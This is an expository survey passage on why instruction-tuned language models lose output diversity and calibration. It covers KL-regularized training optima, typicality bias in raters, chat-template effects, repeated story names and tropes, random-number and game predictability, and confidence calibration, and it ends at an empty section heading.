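$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use these odds to argue that narrow output is often the correct solution to the training problem, so better data or a better optimiser would not prevent it.

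Suppose the reference model tells a familiar joke 30% of the time and a fresher one 10% of the time. The table gives the odds in favour of the familiar joke after ideal training.

| β | Rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 billion to 1 | 3 to 1 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that only 55% of raters prefer the familiar joke and 45% the fresher one. With $\beta$ at 1, training would multiply the original odds by the raters' split, 55/45. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the fresher joke would practically never appear, even though almost half the raters preferred it. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a lead of only 0.1 makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

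The formula doesn't always make the common answer more likely. If the fresher joke had the higher reward, the two would be equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.18, and the fresher one would be more likely at any lower value. A weak penalty concentrates the output on whatever scores highest, so the output is bland only if bland answers score highest.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. That is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. A joke with a one-in-a-billion probability almost certainly won't appear when a user samples 50 jokes.

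The formula gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but real training stops long before it reaches such odds, and a given run may not move the model very far. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests from real users, with a reward model scoring the answers. On a creative test set, variety of meaning fell only from 0.220 to 0.193, the average number of distinct answers barely changed (4.01 to 3.96), and variety of wording rose.

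### Correct answers with equal rewards

RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward. In theory, the odds between two correct answers then stay at their original 3 to 1 for any $\beta$, as in the last column of the table.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) describes the ideal trained model as the base model restricted to correct answers, which is the optimum as the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero. If a base model gives two correct solutions with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10 and is wrong the rest of the time, the ideal trained model gives them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. If the penalty is removed entirely, the objective has no single best solution, because a model that always repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as one that varies its correct answers.

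Training can remove more variety than its objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for either. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The optimum would have kept the original odds, so something in the training process must have widened them.

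Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. In an idealised model that chooses directly between outcomes, they show that the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example with two correct solutions, the average reward is 0.4, so both solutions have an advantage of 0.6. But the common solution's term is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the rare solution's is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. The model samples the common solution more often, so training reinforces it more often, and its lead grows for as long as some attempts still fail.

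Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which seems too strong for language models. Their equation includes only the reward, whereas a KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the optimum. With equal rewards, the effect also weakens as the model approaches perfect accuracy, because the advantages shrink to zero. Collapse is a more serious concern when the penalty is weak or absent, as in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3.

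They tested the idea in a small grid world with four equally rewarded regions. A program trained with GRPO concentrated on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. To cancel the effect of frequency, they divided each reward by how often its outcome had occurred, and the program then learned to reach all four.

There are two other explanations. Dymetman argues that a real network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, and that lowering $\beta$ then drives it towards ever fewer correct outputs. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* attributes the narrowing to reinforcement learning implicitly minimising the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model lightly for leaving out part of the target distribution and heavily for straying outside it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match the whole target whether the KL divergence is forward or reverse, so the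 problem is a target that was narrow to begin with. But in their own experiment with 1 and 2, a few runs ended on 2, the less likely number at the start, and a target that preserves the original odds can't account for that.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

When many jokes or stories are about equally good, small preferences decide which one training favours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters tend to choose the more familiar text. They call this *typicality bias* and link it to findings in psychology that people like what they have encountered before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

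They model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The log-probability serves as a measure of familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data. Substituting this reward into the optimum produces an extra factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

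$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, the exponent is 3, and odds of 3 to 1 between two equally good answers become 27 to 1. This has the same form as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Unlike in the previous examples, the rarer answer becomes less likely relative to the more common one even though both are equally good.

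To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero. Moving an answer from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised its predicted chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

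However, one of two equally correct answers can be clumsy, disorganised or hard to follow, and a base model will probably rate it as less likely. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The strength of the effect is also hard to work out from these numbers, because it depends on the penalty $\beta$ and the length of the answer. The researchers measured the average log-probability per token, but the formula for the optimum uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token is equivalent to only 0.0057 in the formula. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, which would roughly triple odds of a billion to one. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it would be 1.57, which is a strong effect.

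Across four more preference datasets and five base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and because one dataset, UltraFeedback, contains ratings from GPT-4 rather than people.

The crowd workers who preferred pleasant poems to original ones may have shown a similar bias. Such a bias can also affect a model trained without reinforcement learning, as when OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, because a perfectly accurate reward model would still reproduce it.

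### Few teachers and a chat template

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so any loss of variety at that stage must have another cause, most likely a lack of variety in the example answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from the output of just two other models, and in Springer and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a narrower set of stories wrote less varied stories.

The method itself doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues analyse what happens when a model has too few examples to learn a distribution exactly. Suppose the true split between two answers is 50-50, and separate training runs produce models that split them 60-40 or 40-60. The models are right on average, but two answers from any one of them match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Such random error always reduces variety. Systematic error can increase it, for example when the starting model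 spreads its answers more widely than the people it is learning to imitate. The researchers found both outcomes in tests with small transformers and artificial languages.

The chat template is a less obvious influence. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions inside the usual template and as plain text. Across nine tasks, including story completion, common-sense questions and requests for random news, the plain instructions produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When one model wrote 1,024 random news items, those written with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those written from the plain instruction also covered sport, health and politics. The table shows the average embedding distance between ten completions of the same short story.

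| Tuned model | With template | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The special marker tokens are only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless strings increased variety a little, and replacing them with the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it somewhat more, but removing the dialogue layout altogether increased it the most. With the template in place, the model's next-token choices were more predictable, and raising the temperature added less variety.

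Yun and colleagues conclude that the chat template triggers habits the model learned in tuning. Their experiments with fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B suggest how large this effect is. They trained one copy with the template and tested it both with and without it, then trained another on the same data with no chat markers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, template removed | Tuned and tested without markers |
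|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |

Without its template, the tuned model scored close to the base model on all three tests. Removing the template seems to undo much of the tuning's effect, including the useful part. The model's answers to general questions also got worse, according to a reward model that picked the best of up to 32 attempts. Some of the regained variety must come from answers that don't do what the user asked.

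The results in the last column are more encouraging. The model trained without markers kept the gains in mathematics and instruction-following, and its stories for one set of prompts were more varied than the template-trained model's (0.53 against 0.42). The difference was much smaller on two other sets of stories. Its largest gain in variety was on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where the average distance between answers rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Ten answers to the same factual question should not differ that much, so the added variety probably includes many errors.

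### Lighthouse keepers, Elara and the em dash

General explanations for narrow output don't account for which answers a model settles on. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one set of recurring answers to its possible sources. They asked four tuned models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write or tell a story, with no other guidance, and collected 20,000 stories.

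At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. The most common names were Elias (26.5% of stories), Mara and Elara. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

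| Word | The models' stories | Published novels | Olmo 3 pretraining fiction | Olmo 3 tuning fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The models are not reproducing how often people write about lighthouses. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's tuning data, only 3,053 (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few thousand stories disproportionately influence what the model writes.

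The tuning data is a more plausible source for the names than for the lighthouse. Elara is about 90 times as common in the tuning fiction as in the pretraining fiction, but "lighthouse" is only about twice as common, and "keeper" is rarer. The list of 11 words also includes "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so many of the 3,053 stories probably have nothing to do with lighthouses or Elias.

Counting words can't show that these stories caused the habit. Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this directly, which would require removing the stories from the data and retraining the model. They also didn't ask the base model for stories, which would have helped because a word can be rare in pretraining data overall and still be likely after "Write a story".

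A small group of stories could come to dominate a model's output if tuning rules out most of the others. Much of the fiction in the tuning data is fan fiction or has adult content, and models may learn during tuning to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material. If training ruled out 90% of the stories, a harmless group that made up 4% of the original data would make up 40% of what remained. This explanation is speculation, which the paper leaves for later work.

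Models may also inherit these habits from one another. About three quarters of the stories in Olmo 3's tuning data derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. If earlier chatbots already used the name Elara often, a model trained on their stories would learn to do the same. This might also explain why models from different developers share a name that almost never appears in novels.

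A larger study of names suggests that removing particular stories might not help much. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) analysed 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in four languages under various instructions. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. The most common names differed between models and languages, and switching on reasoning made no difference.

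When the researchers banned the names the models favoured, the models began to overuse others. The share of names found in civil registries also fell by more than half, because the models made up more names. The repetition therefore doesn't depend on one list of names. A model that starts afresh with each request and has a strong first choice will repeat it, or repeat the next choice if the first is unavailable. Deleting every instance of "Elara" from the tuning data could well lead the models to overuse another name.

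The use of em dashes, the long dashes that many readers regard as a sign of AI writing, varies even more between developers. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted them in essays by 12 tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even the highest model average was within the human range.

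Freeburg proposes that models pick up the habit of using em dashes in pretraining, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens it. Web pages and software documentation contain a lot of Markdown, a system of plain-text codes for headings, lists and bold type, in which dashes often separate one part from the next. When told to write prose without Markdown, every model dropped nearly all its headings and lists, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per thousand words, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.2. These results fit the proposal, but also simpler explanations, such as that raters think em dashes sound educated.

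The study compares the base and tuned versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base version used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,200. Headings, lists and other Markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Four dashes are too few to say much about base models, but the comparison shows that tuning does not always add stylistic habits. Developers can also change these habits between versions. GPT-5.4 used 1.4 em dashes per thousand words, far fewer than GPT-4.1.

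### How the causes fit together

If tuning only sharpened the base model's output distribution, a tuned model's most common answers would be those that were already most likely under the base model. This usually happened in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with 1 and 2. The river as a metaphor for time may be another example, since people have used it for so long. Elias the lighthouse keeper fits less well, because those words are rare in every kind of pretraining text that Hamilton and Mimno examined.

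Zhang and colleagues treat the base model as the reference in their formula, but in practice the reference is normally the model after SFT. This makes the two patterns easier to reconcile, because SFT on example answers can first make new answers the most likely, and preference training can then make them more likely still.

The sharpening can be large. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain kind of story 4% of the time, and the reward model scores every such story 0.5 above the others. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal trained model writes them 86% of the time. A lead of 0.5 corresponds to winning only about 62% of comparisons. Nobody has shown that lighthouse stories have such an advantage, but the calculation shows that a modest preference could be enough to make them common, even if no set of a few thousand documents had unusual influence.

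The losses of diversity at each stage of Olmo 3's training suggest that several causes contribute. Most of the reasoning model's loss happened during SFT, so neither the reward objective nor the raters can be the main explanation there. The chat model's loss came later, during DPO, which points to preferences as a cause. Reinforcement learning directly from the base model reduced diversity only a little, so the objective doesn't always cause the kind of collapse seen in the experiment with two numbers.

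The evidence is strongest for narrow example answers as a cause of blandness, because Springer and colleagues changed the data while keeping the rest of the training the same. The evidence for preference training is also good, although it is hard to separate the effect of raters' tastes from that of the training objective, which magnifies them. Typicality bias is probably real, but its contribution is uncertain. The chat template, by contrast, changes a model's output without changing its weights. It seems to bring out a narrowness that tuning has already created, along with most of the behaviour that people want from an assistant.

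## Can a tuned model still be random, and does it know how sure it is?

It is easier to judge whether a model picks numbers at random than whether its stories have become too uniform. Every permitted number should come up equally often, but nobody knows how varied stories should be. Confidence also has a clear standard. If a model gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70 should be right.

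### Picking a random number

West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They tested the base model at 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with Meta's Llama Instruct and three stages of Tülu 3 (after SFT, after DPO and the finished model). The base models' answers were fairly even, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, though by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have magnified an existing preference. People also favour 7 when they try to pick a random number, and the models may well have learned this from human text.

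The researchers used the χ² statistic to measure how far the counts were from the even spread expected by chance. The tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from even as the base models. The SFT-only version of Tülu 3 was the most even of the tuned models. Larger models were less even than smaller ones, among both base and tuned models.

West and Potts raised the temperature of the tuned 8-billion-parameter models, to as much as 3.0, until each one's next-token choices were at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the added randomness apparently went into outputs that were not integers from 0 to 10.

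When the researchers asked for ten random numbers in a single answer, the base model was still the most even at 8 billion parameters, with a χ² of 13.9 against 52.3 to 129.1 for the tuned models. But at 70 billion, the three versions of Tülu 3 were more even than the base model, scoring between 18.3 and 22.9 against its 29.2. Llama Instruct was the only tuned model that was less even, at 43.6.

A sequence can use every number equally often without being random. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one such sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, as random draws do, while every tuned model most often produced none. In a sequence without repeats, the first nine numbers leave only two possibilities for the tenth.

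### Playing against an opponent who knows the odds

A model that can run code has little need to produce random numbers itself, so West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, since an opponent can exploit any other strategy.

Each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. If a model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the program plays paper, so the model loses 50% of rounds, ties 25% and wins 25%, for a net score of −25. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. A player who chose all seven equally often would win six rounds in seven. The table shows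 the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| 70-billion-parameter model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Even play, for comparison | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model also did best in both games at 8 billion parameters, though it typically gave its most likely move in rock-paper-scissors a probability of about 50%, well above the ideal of one in three. In some rounds the larger Llama Instruct was almost completely predictable. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, another pattern they share with people.

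SFT caused much of the decline in hide-and-seek, with a 45-point drop before any preference training began. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT caused a drop of only 6 points, and DPO caused a further drop of 13.

An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so these scores overstate what a tuned model would lose in practice. But a rival with access to the same model could estimate its next move by running it many times, so the weakness still matters when a model bargains or competes on someone's behalf.

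### Describing a distribution but failing to sample from it

An even spread is only one kind of randomness. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models a range of target distributions and checked whether repeated, independent requests would reproduce them. They measured the error with the total variation distance,

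$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where $P(x)$ is how often the model gives answer $x$ and $Q(x)$ is how often it should. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no answers in common. Suppose the prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model always answers A. The distance is then ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. Its answer therefore depended only on which option the instruction made likelier. Before the swap, it gave odds of about 2.5 million to one in favour of A. Turning those odds into 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

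To see what tuning contributes, Jang and colleagues compared three matched pairs of base and tuned models on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even choice among five options and two uneven choices among five. They made 200 calls per target at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Base, average error | Tuned, average error | Base, 70/30 split | Tuned, 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
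| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With 200 draws, a perfect sampler would have an error between 0.03 and 0.06 on each target by chance. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average error of 0.54, and the tuned Qwen's errors match that strategy on all five targets. The base models were also mediocre samplers, and each failed badly on both uneven five-way choices. Tuned Llama was an exception on the 70/30 split, which it reproduced almost perfectly.

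Mistral's developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF, so the problem doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the OLMo 2 family, the average error rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone.

The prompts are a possible confound. Base models got three worked examples before each request, while tuned models got the bare request in their chat template. Another experiment removes this difference. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction $\alpha$ of the change back to the base:

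$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha=1.25$ goes a quarter further than the developers' tuning did. Every version got the same prompt with worked examples.

| Fraction of the weight change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
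| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

In almost every case, the error grew with the size of the change. The prompt seems to matter for Qwen2.5, whose tuned version scored 0.459 here and 0.540 in its chat template, but it explains only a small part of the gap.

To test whether long further training on any data would have the same effect, the researchers measured Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the same Qwen2.5 base on trillions more tokens that, according to the paper, were not instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203. This is only one model, but because the extra training did not raise its error, the result suggests that the instruction data and the rewards are the cause.

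Jang and colleagues' main finding is that a model can lose the ability to sample from a distribution and still describe it. They tested ten prompts on GPT-4o. Eight asked for one draw per call, and their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, even though some told the model about its past bias, showed it 20 shuffled examples or gave it a sampling procedure. The other two asked for the whole distribution at once, one as a list of 20 draws and the other as probabilities, and each had an average error of 0.03.

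The sampling procedure required the model to choose a number between 0 and 1 and then look up the matching answer, which for the 70/30 split meant A for anything below 0.7. It failed because GPT-4o's numbers for that target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so by following the procedure correctly the model answered A every time.

The lists of 20 weren't really random either, because GPT-4o's ten lists for each target had almost the same order. Within one answer, a model can use what it has already written to add whatever is missing, as Tülu 3 presumably did when it avoided repeats. Separate calls share no record of earlier answers, so the right proportions have to come from the model's probabilities.

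The prompt in this comparison stated each target, so describing a 70/30 split required little more than copying the numbers. Opinion surveys provide stronger evidence because the prompt did not give the distribution, and describing it still produced about half the error of sampling from simulated respondents.

Base models could describe the targets too. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote lists of 20, the base version's average error was 0.08 and the tuned version's 0.06. Tuning thus left this ability intact, or slightly better, while the error from separate calls nearly doubled. (Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method for restoring variety, makes use of the same gap.)

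"Cannot" in the paper's title is too strong as a general claim, given tuned Llama's result on the 70/30 split. The problem also varies a lot among newer models. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. GPT-5.4's average error on the five targets was 0.29, against 0.52 for GPT-4o. All five newer models that Jang and colleagues tested could describe every target to within 0.05.

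### Calibration before and after tuning

If a model gives the same answer every time, the agreement among its answers no longer shows how likely that answer is to be right. Calibration measures this link between probability and accuracy. The usual score, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

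Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A low error doesn't make a model useful, because a model that guesses at random on true-or-false questions and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

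OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that tuning can worsen calibration. It plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions and showed that the base model was close to perfectly calibrated, while the tuned model was not. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that tuning also generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities.

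An earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The models were well calibrated, and the larger ones more so, although replacing an option with "none of the above" made their calibration much worse. The RLHF versions looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

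A temperature of 2.5 lowers an answer's calculated probability from 95% to about 76% when it has only one rival. If tuning had only raised every probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled, this temperature would restore the original values exactly. In theory, typicality bias produces that kind of sharpening. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no single temperature could undo.

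That helps explain why a higher temperature worked here but not for random numbers. Scoring on a multiple-choice test can be limited to the permitted letters, so it doesn't matter if a higher temperature also makes other outputs more likely. Raising the temperature also flattens all the probabilities in the same way without changing which answer is most likely, so a model that favors 7 will still favor it.

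Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, addressed part of this by predicting a separate temperature for each token. They reported improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the performance gains from RLHF. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses a base model to correct a tuned model's confidence, without any labelled answers. The two models evidently don't have to come from the same developer. On medical exam questions, a base Gemma model with 12 billion parameters had a calibration error of 4.4%, and using it to correct the far larger DeepSeek-V3 left DeepSeek-V3 with an error of 6.7%.

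### Calibration over meanings

Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions because one token contains the whole answer. In ordinary text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of a single answer among many strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group was right.

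Researchers ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Almost all the base models, including ones with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that learning to predict tokens should also produce good calibration over meanings, because an overconfident base model could easily reduce its loss. If the model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each of a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should find such a simple correction. The paper proves that a model is perfectly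 calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss. The claim that pretraining finds these corrections is a plausible assumption with partial support.

To make "Paris" less likely overall, a model must adjust its very first word, so it must also be able to estimate, from the question alone, how often it will end up saying Paris. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's final answers before it wrote anything. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model was usually well calibrated.

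Reinforcement learning has no comparable incentive. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, and the model earns one point for each correct answer. Giving the first answer every time earns 0.7 points on average, while giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A KL penalty weakens this pressure towards a single answer but does not remove it.

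SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so under the theory, an SFT model can stay calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and the SFT and DPO stages of Zephyr. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is compatible with the large loss of variety that SFT caused in Olmo 3, because a model trained on the answers of one or two teacher models can match those answers closely and still be overconfident about the facts.

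Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On GSM8K the base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others, which is when majority voting helps most. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics problems. The agreement among a reasoning model's answers therefore needs checking on each kind of task before anyone treats it as a probability.

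### Asking the model how sure it is

Sampling 50 answers takes a lot of compute, but a user can ask the model for a percentage instead. Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches in five tuned models. They estimated each model's own probability from ten sampled answers, then prompted it for a guess and the chance that the guess was right. In another version, they prompted it for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the calibration error on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

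| Model | From ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Considering alternatives accounted for most of the difference on this test. On TriviaQA, a single guess was often enough, and GPT-4's error fell from 0.078 to 0.024. This resembles what Jang and colleagues found with distributions, since a model can write down a probability that its repeated answers don't reflect.

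The evidence for stated confidence is weaker than the table suggests. Samples from the Claude models used a top-p of 0.7, which inflates the agreement among them. Stated confidence was also sometimes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 70B Chat's score for this fell from 0.865 to 0.793 with one guess, even though its calibration error halved. The study didn't test stated confidence in base models, so it can't show whether tuning improved the ability to state confidence or just made it easier to use.

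Later work has been less encouraging. In one set of results on TriviaQA, *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports an error of 0.369 for stated percentages and 0.323 for the model's own probabilities. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, cites a growing number of studies in which models express too much confidence and notes that reinforcement learning can make this worse.

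Most users never ask a model for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives a reason to expect that tuning discourages hedged answers. A public reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with a confident phrase and −1.86 to statements with a hedge. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Even at the maximum temperature, the models in the study produced confident phrases more often than hedges.

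## Whose opinions and behaviour does each kind of model reflect?

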